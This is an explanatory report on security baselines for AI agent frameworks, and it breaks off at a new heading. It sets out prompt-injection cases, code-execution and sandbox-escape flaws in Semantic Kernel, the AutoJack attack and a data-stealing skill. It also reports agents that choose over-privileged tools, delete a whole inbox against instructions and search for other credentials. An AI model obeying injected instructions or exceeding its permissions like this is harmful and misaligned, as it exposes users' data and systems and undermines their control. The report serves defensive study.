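# Security baselines for AI agent frameworks: design weaknesses and how they are assessed

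## What is an agent framework, and what is a security baseline for one?

An AI agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, which are functions that read files, fetch web pages, run commands or send messages. A language model on its own only produces text. The framework reads that text, runs any tool named in it and returns the result to the model, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. Developers can build agents on general-purpose frameworks such as Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, LangChain and CrewAI. Some products, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, ship with their own framework, usually called a harness.

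Tools make old problems more serious. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) noted that a manipulated agent takes a bad action, rather than just giving a bad answer as a manipulated chatbot would. A security baseline is a minimum set of security requirements for checking a product, or one installation of it, before trusting it to take actions. Most of the public evidence on how agent frameworks fail dates from 2025 and 2026.

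### One request through the loop

Suppose the owner of a small firm has an assistant with tools to read the owner's email, open web pages, search private files, run commands on the owner's computer and send messages from the owner's account. One morning the owner asks it to check the new prices the printer supplier has emailed against the firm's contract, and to tell Maria in accounts whether the firm has to accept the increase.

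The framework assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before each output. The owner's request is a small part of it. The context also includes the developer's standing instructions and a definition of every tool, which gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and its parameters. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these definitions go into the system message, which carries the developer's instructions. The model receives a tool's definition and, later, its result, but never the code behind it, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains.

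When a step requires a tool, the model returns a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a text format for structured data. The framework extracts the arguments, runs the function, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back for another round. The loop ends when the model returns something other than a tool call. The printer request might take six rounds:

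| Round | New text in the model's context | What the model returns | What the framework executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's instructions, tool definitions, owner's request | A call to read email, with the supplier's name | A query to the mail server under the owner's login |
| 2 | The supplier's email, with a link to a price list | A call to open the link | A web request |
| 3 | The web page | A call to search files for the printer contract | A search of the owner's private folders |
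| 4 | The contract's clause on price rises | A call to run a short calculation | A command on the owner's computer |
| 5 | The percentage increase | A call to send Maria a message | A message from the owner's account |
| 6 | Confirmation that the message went out | A final answer in plain text | Nothing |

Everything in the right-hand column happens under the owner's name. In round 4 the model outputs a line of text, and the framework runs it as a process with whatever rights the assistant has on that computer. The context also collects text written by other people. By round 4 it holds an email from the supplier, a web page and a private contract.

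The loop itself does not require a pause before the message goes to Maria. The ready-made loop in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* runs tools automatically when the model calls them, and developers who want a person to approve a step have to write the loop by hand. Web search, web fetching and code execution run on Anthropic's servers instead of in the developer's code, and the application usually receives the record of such a call only after the call has finished. Anthropic would then have to perform any check on the web address in round 2.

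### Where security can fail

Suppose the supplier's email contains a line telling the reader to forward the owner's last ten messages to an outside address. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes almost exactly this case and says that a vulnerable model might comply. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so the owner may never see it. Instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, and according to Anthropic's comments to NIST, an agent has "no reliable way" to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it.

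If the assistant forwards the messages, the most visible failure is that the model produced a tool call its user never wanted. Training can make this rarer. Anthropic also monitors live traffic and hires outside testers to attack its systems, but it doesn't guarantee that these measures will prevent such failures.

A framework's code can fail even when the model works as intended. Microsoft (2026) reported two critical flaws that its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, and attributed them to how the framework and its tools trusted the model's output. In one, the developers had accidentally marked a file-download function as a tool, which let the model choose where on the host computer to save a file. Training the model could not have properly fixed this flaw. Microsoft removed the function from the model's list of tools and added a check on the destination folder for developers who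 call the function from their own code.

The deployer is the person or firm that installs the assistant and decides what it can access. A deployer who gives the file-search tool access to the whole drive when it only needs the contracts folder creates a weakness that neither the model's developer nor the framework's maintainers can patch. The deployer's choice of permissions also affects the risk. In Anthropic's apps, a user can set each action to always run, require approval or stay blocked, and an assistant that can always send messages poses a different risk from one that needs approval.

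Anthropic counts four components: the model, the harness (its term for the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools and the environment. This account's coarser division into three places better reflects who can fix the problem, though it is less clear for default settings. The other Semantic Kernel flaw affected agents that used a particular search component in its default configuration, so a deployer who had changed nothing could be exposed. It seems fairer to count a dangerous default against the framework.

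### NIST's three sources of risk

Knowing where a failure occurred does not tell us what caused it. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public for information on agent security. NIST's announcement of 12 January, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, lists three sources of risk. The first is hostile data, such as the supplier's email. The second is an insecure model, such as one trained on poisoned data, which could make the owner's assistant misbehave even when every email in the inbox is harmless. The third is a model that takes harmful actions without any attacker, perhaps because it meets its goal as literally stated but not as intended.

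The formal notice, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), groups the threats slightly differently from the announcement. It puts data poisoning, which happens at training time, in the same category as indirect prompt injection, which happens at run time, and puts models with deliberate backdoors in another. Incident counts by NIST category can therefore vary with the version used. The announcement's grouping is probably more useful to a deployer, because it separates attacks that arrive through the agent's inputs from problems already in the model.

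An agent can cause harm even when no one is attacking it. Anthropic describes an agent whose user tells it to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either, which is a reasonable reading of the request. Another agent has no access to email and passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Both agents stay within their permissions, so a test built around attacks would not catch either case.

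NIST's request sets aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks. That is sensible for a document about new risks, but a baseline for frameworks must include them. The Semantic Kernel flaws involved both kinds of weakness. Prompt injection supplied the hostile input, and familiar programming faults turned it into remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run chosen code on someone else's machine. Microsoft compares the situation to early web applications that passed visitors' input straight into database queries. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among those who answered NIST that agents bring novel threats and that established security principles still apply, though they need adapting.

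### Boundaries, add-ons and advisories

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and should be checked. The assistant has an obvious one where outside text enters the context, and another, easier to overlook, where a tool call becomes an action. For the second, Microsoft advises treating every parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

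Two older ideas, sandboxing and least privilege, limit the damage when a check fails. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. According to NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox*, an application in one usually cannot reach the file system or the network. The calculation in round 4 could run in a sandbox just as well. Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. The definition in NIST's *least privilege* covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that dates back to at least 2015 and fits the assistant well.

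Few deployers write all their own tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common protocol through which agents discover and call tools on separate servers. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, distinguishes the host (the application the user uses), the server (which provides tools and data) and the client (a connector inside the host that serves exactly one server). If the owner's file search came from an MCP server run by another company, that company's output would enter the context too. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of MCP software development kits above 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. SecurityWeek, citing an analysis by the security company Akamai, reports that the 2026 version leaves server developers and platform operators with security decisions that the protocol used to enforce.

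A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an agent can do. In Agent Skills, an open format that Anthropic originally developed, a skill is a folder with one required file of instructions. The agent loads only the skill's name and description at startup, reads the full instructions when a task matches, and may then run scripts from the same folder. If a stranger wrote a skill for comparing supplier contracts, its text would enter the context as guidance for the agent to follow, a more privileged position than that of a supplier's email.

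When somebody finds a flaw in any of this software, the maintainers normally publish an advisory describing the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. The vulnerability gets a CVE, a public identifier. For example, CVE-2026-25592 is the file-download flaw in versions of Semantic Kernel's .NET development kit older than 1.71.0. A CWE is an entry in the standard catalogue of weakness types, so flaws in unrelated products can share one. CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10. All three describe faults in products, so there will generally be no CVE for the weakness the owner created by giving the assistant access to the whole drive. This is one reason a list of advisories cannot replace a baseline.

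### What counts as a baseline

NIST's glossary includes a security sense of *baseline*, the one that matters for agent frameworks, which is a predefined set of controls for the protection needs of a group or organisation. A control is one safeguard, such as logging every tool call. The glossary also includes an engineering sense, a record of a system's hardware, software and documentation at a given moment.

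NIST has maintained such baselines for ordinary information systems for years. *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, which NIST published in 2020, has separate security baselines for low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact systems, plus a privacy baseline that applies to all of them. It also includes guidance on tailoring the baselines and on writing overlays, which adapt them to a particular technology or community. The same approach suits agents, because the minimum protection an agent needs depends on what it can do. An assistant that only opens web pages needs less protection than one that also reads contracts and sends messages.

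Lists of top risks, test benchmarks and certifications differ from baselines, though people often use them as if they were the same. An owner can learn about prompt injection from a list of top risks, but not whether this particular installation is good enough. A test benchmark runs a fixed set of tasks or attacks against an agent and produces a number, typically the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. This number can be used to compare agents, but somebody still has to decide what rate is acceptable. A certification is a formal statement, usually from an outside body, that a product met certain requirements at the time of assessment. Certification requires an existing set of requirements, whereas an owner can work through a baseline alone and benefit from it without getting a certificate.

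An assessor can work through a baseline only if its requirements are checkable, and many security rules are not. "The assistant should have only the access it needs" is a sound principle, but two honest assessors could disagree about whether an installation satisfies it. A checkable version is that the file-search tool must run under its own account, which can read only the contracts folder. An assessor can test this by logging in as that account and trying to open a payroll file. The attempt must fail and leave an entry in the log. This version names the component and its limit, and the test result does not depend on the assessor's opinion of the product.

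arc42's *Least privilege*, from a project that publishes guidance for software architects, treats the same principle in this way. One of its tests takes over a service account in a test environment and confirms that the account cannot reach anything outside its assigned scope. Another covers emergency access, which must have an approved ticket, an automatic expiry (four hours, for instance) and a review within a set time, such as two business days. The exact numbers are open to argument, but an assessor can see at once whether a deployment meets them.

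A precise requirement covers only the behavior it specifies. The owner's assistant could pass the payroll test and still mail the printer contract to a stranger, because the contract is in the one folder the tool may read. Preventing that takes a requirement on another tool, for example that any message to an address outside the firm waits for the owner's approval. Some properties, such as "the model ignores instructions in emails", can't be checked with a definite yes or no the way access to the payroll file can. A tester can only try a finite number of emails and report how often the model obeyed the instructions in them. A baseline can require such a test and set a maximum for that rate.

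## Which design choices create the risk?

Before the owner typed the printer request, someone had decided which functions the model could call, how freely it could fill in their parameters, whose login the functions used and when a person had to approve a call. These decisions make the assistant useful, but they also determine how much damage it can do when the model misbehaves.

### Functions the model can call

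A developer can expose another function to the model with a few lines of code, and Semantic Kernel's developers did so by accident. More often, a connector includes functions that nobody requested. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, some email-summary tools can also send and delete email without confirmation. Permissions also accumulate over time, because developers request more access for new features and do not withdraw it when they retire a feature.

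Excess permission is the access granted minus the access the task needs. Suppose the assistant's email connector offers eight functions and its file search covers a drive of 5,000 documents. The printer request needs only two functions (read a message and send a message) and one document, the contract. The excess is six functions and 4,999 documents. Restricting the search to a contracts folder of 40 documents reduces the excess documents to 39.

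Models do not always leave the spare functions alone. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete it. The ordinary tools first returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. A case counted as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool while an ordinary one was still untried. Six of the models did this in more than 30% of cases. The small open model Qwen3-8B reached 64.9%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2, for example, picked a powerful tool 5 times before trying any ordinary tool, 13 times after trying one and 35 times after trying two.

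*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates on email, shopping and file tasks, with no attacker involved. When ten models had to pick one skill from a library of 20, they failed between 35.5% and 52.7% of the time, mostly by choosing a broader skill than the request needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 40.3% of the time. The large gap between its two figures suggests that neither is a fixed property of the model. The design of the options probably matters, since Li and colleagues made the broader skills more convenient, with fewer parameters to fill in. Their second test, on choosing tools within a skill, gave over-privilege rates of 43.8% to 61.2%, but it counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged, even a harmless one.

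Telling the model how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 tasks on eight models, labelling every tool with its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas irrelevant labels in the same format did not help. Even in the best result, where the labels were combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to only 51.1%. A developer who leaves the powerful tool off the list for a task does not have to rely on the model to avoid it.

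### Parameters the model can set

A single messaging tool can serve every recipient because the model fills in the address. This flexibility is also a weakness, as a banking example in *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows. An agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent order from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker who can add text to the notice wants the agent to call the same update function on a different standing order, with the attacker's account as the recipient. A safeguard that checks only the tool's name has to allow both calls or refuse both.

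The framework can limit the damage by checking values as well as names. For the printer request, it could accept only recipients from the firm's address book and only file paths inside the contracts folder. Such checks also catch honest errors. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asks an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. An ownership check would block the deletion if the job belonged to someone else, without having to judge what the user meant.

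Sharma and colleagues also offer a way to measure excess permission at this finer level. They present a safeguard with calls that the task does not need, including calls that the agent never made, and record which ones it would allow. Each call has a weight: 1 for a reversible read, 3 for a reversible action affecting someone else, 9 for an irreversible action affecting only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action affecting someone else or involving money. The score is

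leakage = total weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of the unneeded calls tested.

If an agent attempts two unneeded reads and one payment to a stranger, the payment might carry 27 of the total weight of 29. A safeguard that blocks only the reads then lets through one call in three, but its leakage is 27/29, or 93%. The weights are a judgment, and other weights could rank safeguards differently, but a plain count of calls would still clearly be worse here.

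Across 97 tasks, the five safeguards tested varied widely in how much privilege they left open. Two of them differed by less than 0.009 in leakage, but the slightly tighter one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. Tight permissions therefore do not have to make an agent useless.

### Credentials and the confused deputy

Running every tool under the owner's login avoids setting up new accounts, but it also creates what security engineers call a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without the privilege can trick into acting for them. For example, a printer supplier cannot open the owner's files, but the assistant can, and a line in the supplier's email might be enough to make the assistant search them for the supplier. The file system would return the files because the login is valid.

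Attackers can sometimes exploit an agent without tricking its model. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security found a flaw that allowed this in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. A click could start any of the assistant's nine built-in tasks, but the assistant did not check that a person had made the click. This design fault let any other browser extension start a task and use the assistant's access to the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high by default, and critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking.

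Giving each tool its own narrow account does not prevent the confused deputy problem, but it limits what the deputy can give away. The account's credentials also need protection from the agent itself. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to other tasks. One defence is to keep credentials out of reach of anything the model can run. The security company Sophos points to nono, a program that sets limits the model cannot override. It uses the operating system's kernel to block access to sensitive paths and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory.

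### Memory

Memory lets an agent recall a month later that Maria handles supplier invoices. But the agent can also save text from a stranger's email and later retrieve it as its own note, with no record of its source.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) analysed the source code of three open-source frameworks and found 31 files or other saved states that re-enter the model's context. They withheld the frameworks' names while the maintainers worked on fixes. They describe a danger in which the agent saves text that an attacker has influenced, reads it again later, and then takes a high-risk action. If the agent has permission for every step, ordinary access control does not catch the sequence.

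Zha and Wang propose breaking the attack chain in several places. The framework can lock the instruction files that load automatically, store memories as typed entries instead of free-form summaries, and withdraw high-risk tools once the agent has read outside text. Together these controls blocked every attack chain the researchers had demonstrated. Their proof that the defence works in general assumes that the framework keeps outside text labelled as such through every copy and summary, which seems hard to guarantee.

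An agent can cause harm when its framework drops a safety instruction from its context. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal assistants, deleted a user's entire inbox after the user had told it not to delete any emails. The framework had compressed a long context to make room and dropped that instruction. A rule in the framework's own code that blocks deletion would have survived the compression.

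### Installed skills and MCP servers

Installing someone else's skill saves the owner from writing one, but it lets the skill's developer decide what the skill does. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that tracks hours of focused work. When a user asks for a graph of the last seven days, the user gets it, but the skill also directs the agent to collect details of the computer and its command history and send them to an outside account.

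Wu and colleagues count an action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or if the task can succeed without it. They confirmed over-privilege in 6,590 (9.6%) of 68,312 working skills from public marketplaces. Most of these skills need not be malicious, since a skill that uploads a report counts as over-privileged if one of the test requests asked only for a local summary, even though other users want the upload. When Wu and colleagues rewrote skills so that such actions ran only when the task called for them, the number of over-privileged actions fell by 88.56%, and every legitimate task they tested still worked.

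MCP servers raise a similar problem, because the model judges a tool by the name and description that the server's developer supplies. A deployer can review a server or skill before installing it, pin the version, run its code in a sandbox and review it again when an update requires wider access. Marketplaces could do some of this work for all deployers, but Ying and colleagues found that ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, published submissions without a rigorous code audit or a signature check, and attackers used it to distribute malware.

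### Trust in local connections

Parts of an agent framework often communicate over the loopback address, which a computer uses to reach itself. Skipping the login for these connections is convenient but risky. Outside machines can't connect directly, but the user's browser runs on the same computer and opens pages written by strangers. Ying and colleagues trace CVE-2026-25253 to OpenClaw exempting loopback connections from strict authentication. If a user clicked a malicious link, an attacker could steal the token that controlled the agent and then run code on the user's machine.

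The fix is to authenticate local connections like any others and to check which program or page opened them. A sandbox reduces the damage if these checks fail. Ying and colleagues criticise OpenClaw for running agents directly on the user's machine with the user's full disk access. Sophos notes that OpenClaw can run tool calls in separate containers, but only if the user turns the feature on. Both accounts can be true, since the criticism applies to the default settings.

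### When safe tools combine badly

The worst problem comes from combining tools, so checking each tool separately misses it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. His example is the MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes that anyone can see. An attacker with no access to the private code could use the agent as a confused deputy to get it.

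Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval. Property [C] is wider than Willison's third capability. An assistant that can delete the owner's mailbox but cannot send anything out falls outside the trifecta, yet it breaks Meta's rule. Here is how the printer assistant's tools compare:

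| Tool | Untrusted content [A] | Private data [B] | Can send data out | Changes state or communicates [C] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open web pages | Yes | No | Yes, inside the address it requests | Yes |
| Search private files | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Run commands | Yes, if online | Yes | Yes, if online | Yes |
| Send messages | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Removing the messaging tool would achieve little, because email and web pages together still complete the trifecta, and a command tool with internet access completes it alone.

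Closing every way out breaks the combination. The owner could allow messages only to colleagues and run commands without a network connection. Messages should also be in plain text, because an image that loads from an outside server can carry data away. For web pages, Willison (2026) describes a rule in Anthropic's web-fetching tool that lets it open only addresses that the user typed or that a search returned. Anthropic removed an exception for links inside fetched pages after a researcher showed that it could leak personal details. Under this rule, the assistant could not follow the link in the supplier's email until the owner pasted it into the chat. It also could no longer write to customers or suppliers on its own. Otherwise the printer request would work as before.

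Removing untrusted content or private data would limit the assistant more than removing its ability to send data out. To avoid untrusted content, it could read email only from trusted senders, so it would ignore new customers, and it would still be exposed if an attacker took over the supplier's account. Without private data, it could not open the contract to fulfill the request. Willison also considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest of the three to remove.

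Some harm is still possible even then. The supplier's web page could cause the model to state falsely that the contract obliges the firm to accept the increase, and Maria would receive that statement from the owner's account. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover misinformation in the agent's answers, excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes.

Meta also allows an agent to switch configuration mid-session. The assistant could read the supplier's page first, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens the contract. Memory complicates this because Meta counts the properties within a single session. A note saved on Monday from a supplier's email brings untrusted text into Tuesday's session, even if the assistant reads no email on Tuesday. It would be safer to count any memory containing outside text as [A].

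### Does human approval protect anyone?

Meta's rule depends on a person to supervise an agent that has all three properties. In Claude Code, people approve 93% of requests according to Anthropic's engineering post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates do not prove that people are careless, since most requests are harmless and should be approved. The important measure is how often people refuse the requests they should refuse.

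Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing a feature it was about to make the default, and the testers had none of their own files at stake. Both are reasons for caution about the comparison, but they seem unlikely to explain a 75-point gap.

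Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found better results among people outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. The task was easier because the prompts were few and described each action in plain language, and participants had no other work to do. Several of the unwanted actions were also mild. Of 34 participants, 30 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

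The results from Yan's other two groups are more worrying for anyone who relies on approval. In one group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven unwanted actions, and participants approved 46% of them. In the other, participants wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. This group blocked a smaller share of unwanted actions than the group asked to approve every action, by about 20 percentage points.

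For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figures are probably worse.

The wording of approval prompts contributes to the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, automatic approval to 80, and uninformative prompts to 31. For example, a prompt may display a command to run a script without showing what the script will do.

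So routine approval is a weak safeguard, and more prompts could weaken it further. Fewer, clearer prompts might work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Users may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they do appear to read them. In the printer task, one prompt showing the exact message to Maria would probably do more good than a prompt in each of the first five rounds.

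### Fixed rules or the model's judgment?

The main alternative to asking a person is to let software decide, either by a fixed rule or by a model's judgment. A rule enforced outside the model produces the same result every time, and no text in an email can change it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for example, limits the outbound network requests that could carry ChatGPT users' data to an attacker, though it does not stop prompt injection from reaching the model. Willison prefers such rules because attackers can keep trying, and if a defence stops 99% of attacks, they will look for the 1% that gets through.

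But a fixed rule applies regardless of what the user wants. A ban on outside messages blocks an urgent quote to a customer as well as a stolen contract. Someone also has to write the rule and keep it current, and users who find a strict rule annoying may switch it off.

Claude Code's auto mode shows why some permission decisions need judgment. Fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits inside the project folder. A separate model evaluates all other actions, using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results, which could contain planted text, and the agent's explanations, which could sway the model. Unlike a simple rule about deletion, this model can recognise that "clean up old branches" does not clearly authorise deleting branches on a shared server.

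In Anthropic's engineering tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The 17% is only a rough estimate because it represents about nine cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. In a later test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but wants more independent confirmation of the Trajectory Labs result.

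A model's judgment can also vary. Sharma and colleagues found that leakage varied with the model making the decisions and when they repeated the same questions. Fixed rules have the same problem if a model decides what they apply to. Yan had a model label tools by their consequences and then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

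It is sensible to use fixed rules where a single failure would be serious and the limit is easy to state, such as no messages outside the firm without approval and no access outside the contracts folder. A model can then judge the actions those rules permit. Deployers should check whether a protection is a fixed rule or a model's judgement, because product names can obscure the difference. For example, auto mode has "hard denies" for actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but these still depend on the classifier recognising such actions.

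## What have framework makers and security companies found?

A fixed rule is only as reliable as the code that enforces it. In May 2026 Microsoft began a research series on agent frameworks with a report on its own product, Semantic Kernel, which described the two critical flaws mentioned earlier. In both cases the developers had seen the danger and built a safeguard, but the safeguard was incomplete.

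### A search filter that ran as code

The first flaw, CVE-2026-26030, was in how Semantic Kernel searched a small database held in memory. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated it with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework then filtered out hotels elsewhere by inserting that word into a line of Python code and running the line. An attacker who could influence the model through prompt injection could get it to supply code instead of a city name, and the framework would run that code on the host computer.

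Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated this and written a validator. It accepted only one type of Python expression, rejected any that contained a name from a list of dangerous operations, and ran the rest with Python's built-in functions removed. But a blocklist must include every dangerous name to work, and Python usually offers several ways to reach the same operation. The researchers found one that the list did not cover.

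The repaired version relies mainly on allowlists. A filter may contain comparisons, simple logic, arithmetic and fixed values, and may call only approved functions. It may refer to only one variable, the record being examined. Microsoft kept a blocklist for some dangerous attributes as an extra layer.

Gaps in an allowlist are easier to notice than gaps in a blocklist. If developers leave a harmless operation off an allowlist, a user's search stops working and the developers hear about it, whereas a dangerous operation missing from a blocklist causes no visible problem until an attacker finds it. Weak filtering is a concern well beyond Microsoft. According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), a survey by the security company Adversa AI found that attackers could get harmful commands past the filters of nearly all the agents it examined.

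The repaired filter still puts the model's text inside a line of code, so its safety depends on the allowlists being correct. Plain code that compares each hotel's city with the city name the model supplies would not need allowlists, but it would be less flexible, which is presumably why the developers did not choose it.

The flaw affected only agents that used Semantic Kernel for Python before version 1.39.4, with the in-memory database behind the search tool and the default filter settings. The attacker also needed a way to put text in front of the model, which is fairly easy when the assistant reads email.

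Upgrading fixes the flaw without any change to the agent, but it does not show whether someone exploited the flaw beforehand. Microsoft tells deployers to check for this by searching the host computer's records from the period when a vulnerable version was installed. A command line started by the agent's process would be one warning sign. Deployers who kept no such records have no good way to find out.

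### A way around the sandbox

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, is that Semantic Kernel's developers accidentally let the model call the file-download function. Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs the model's Python code in a cloud sandbox with its own file system, to keep the code from affecting the computer running the agent. The flaw is serious because the plugin's helper functions, which developers use to move files in and out of the sandbox, run on that computer.

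The download helper did not check which file the model chose or where the file would go. An attacker who influenced the model could make it create a harmful program inside the sandbox and have the helper copy that program to a folder whose contents the computer runs at the next sign-in. The attacker did not need a flaw in the sandbox, because the framework itself copied the file out.

Removing the model's access to the function broke this chain. The upload helper in both the Python and .NET kits had the same fault in the other direction. It accepted any file path on the host, so prompt injection could have moved private files, including credentials, into the sandbox. Microsoft describes the new path protections for uploads as opt-in, so they only help developers who turn them on.

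Microsoft treats every agent on an unpatched .NET kit as vulnerable. An agent that never loaded the sandbox plugin presumably never offered the function to its model, but upgrading is easier than proving that. An assessor can check for this type of fault without attacking anything, by printing the list of tools the framework sends to the model and asking the developers whether they meant to include each one.

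### AutoJack and the local service

The second report in the series, from June 2026, described an attack that Microsoft called AutoJack. It targeted AutoGen Studio, an interface for building prototypes with AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for systems of several agents. For example, a developer might run AutoGen Studio on a laptop alongside an agent that summarises web pages. If a user asked the agent to summarise an attacker's page, code in the page could connect to AutoGen Studio and make it start any program under the developer's account. The attack could succeed without the model doing anything improper.

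Three faults combined to make this possible. First, AutoGen Studio accepted MCP connections that appeared to come from the same computer. This is a sensible way to block outside web pages open in a person's browser, but according to Microsoft it fails when the agent's own browser runs on that computer, because the pages it loads also appear local. Second, the login check skipped MCP connections on the assumption that the MCP code would check them, which it never did, so turning on login protected the rest of the application but not these connections. Third, AutoGen Studio ran whatever program the connection request specified.

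The maintainers fixed the last two faults. They moved the program's details out of the connection request and into a record on the server, and AutoGen Studio now refuses any connection that does not match a stored record. MCP requests also go through the normal login check, though this does little for a developer who has login switched off. Microsoft advises other developers to keep a list of programs that an MCP connection may start, but its account of the repairs does not mention such a list in AutoGen Studio. Microsoft's advice to run browsing agents on a different machine from AutoGen Studio, or to put the two in separate containers, therefore still seems worth following.

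Accounts differ on who was exposed. Microsoft reports that the vulnerable code never reached a release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and that the flaw affected only people who built AutoGen Studio from its source code on GitHub during a certain period. Its researchers downloaded the current release, 0.4.2.2, and searched all 55 Python files without finding the MCP connection. The ordinary install command fetches this version, so people who used that command were not exposed.

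But Microsoft's broader statement is wrong. The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-release versions from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable code in both. Developers get these versions only if they request them. The pepy.tech download statistics page *autogenstudio* dates the second to 23 July 2025, nearly a year before Microsoft's report. In June 2026, PyPI had no fixed package, so anyone who had installed a pre-release had to build the fixed version from GitHub.

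Probably few people were affected, but they are the people most likely to have read "never included in a PyPI release" and stopped worrying. Microsoft's report gives a CWE weakness type for each of the three faults but no CVE for the attack, so a scanner that matches installed software against CVEs might not have warned them either. Exact version numbers also matter when the maker's code is sound. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that, in November 2026, two PyPI releases of another Microsoft framework contained code that stole credentials.

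Microsoft's first report promised that the next would cover similar flaws in other makers' frameworks, but AutoJack was about another Microsoft project. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a related post from November, is about poisoned training data and models. As of early December 2026, Microsoft does not appear to have published the promised findings. It has said that it will not share findings before the maintainers have dealt with them, so it may be waiting for the other makers to release fixes, which would be good practice.

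### The LangGraph chain

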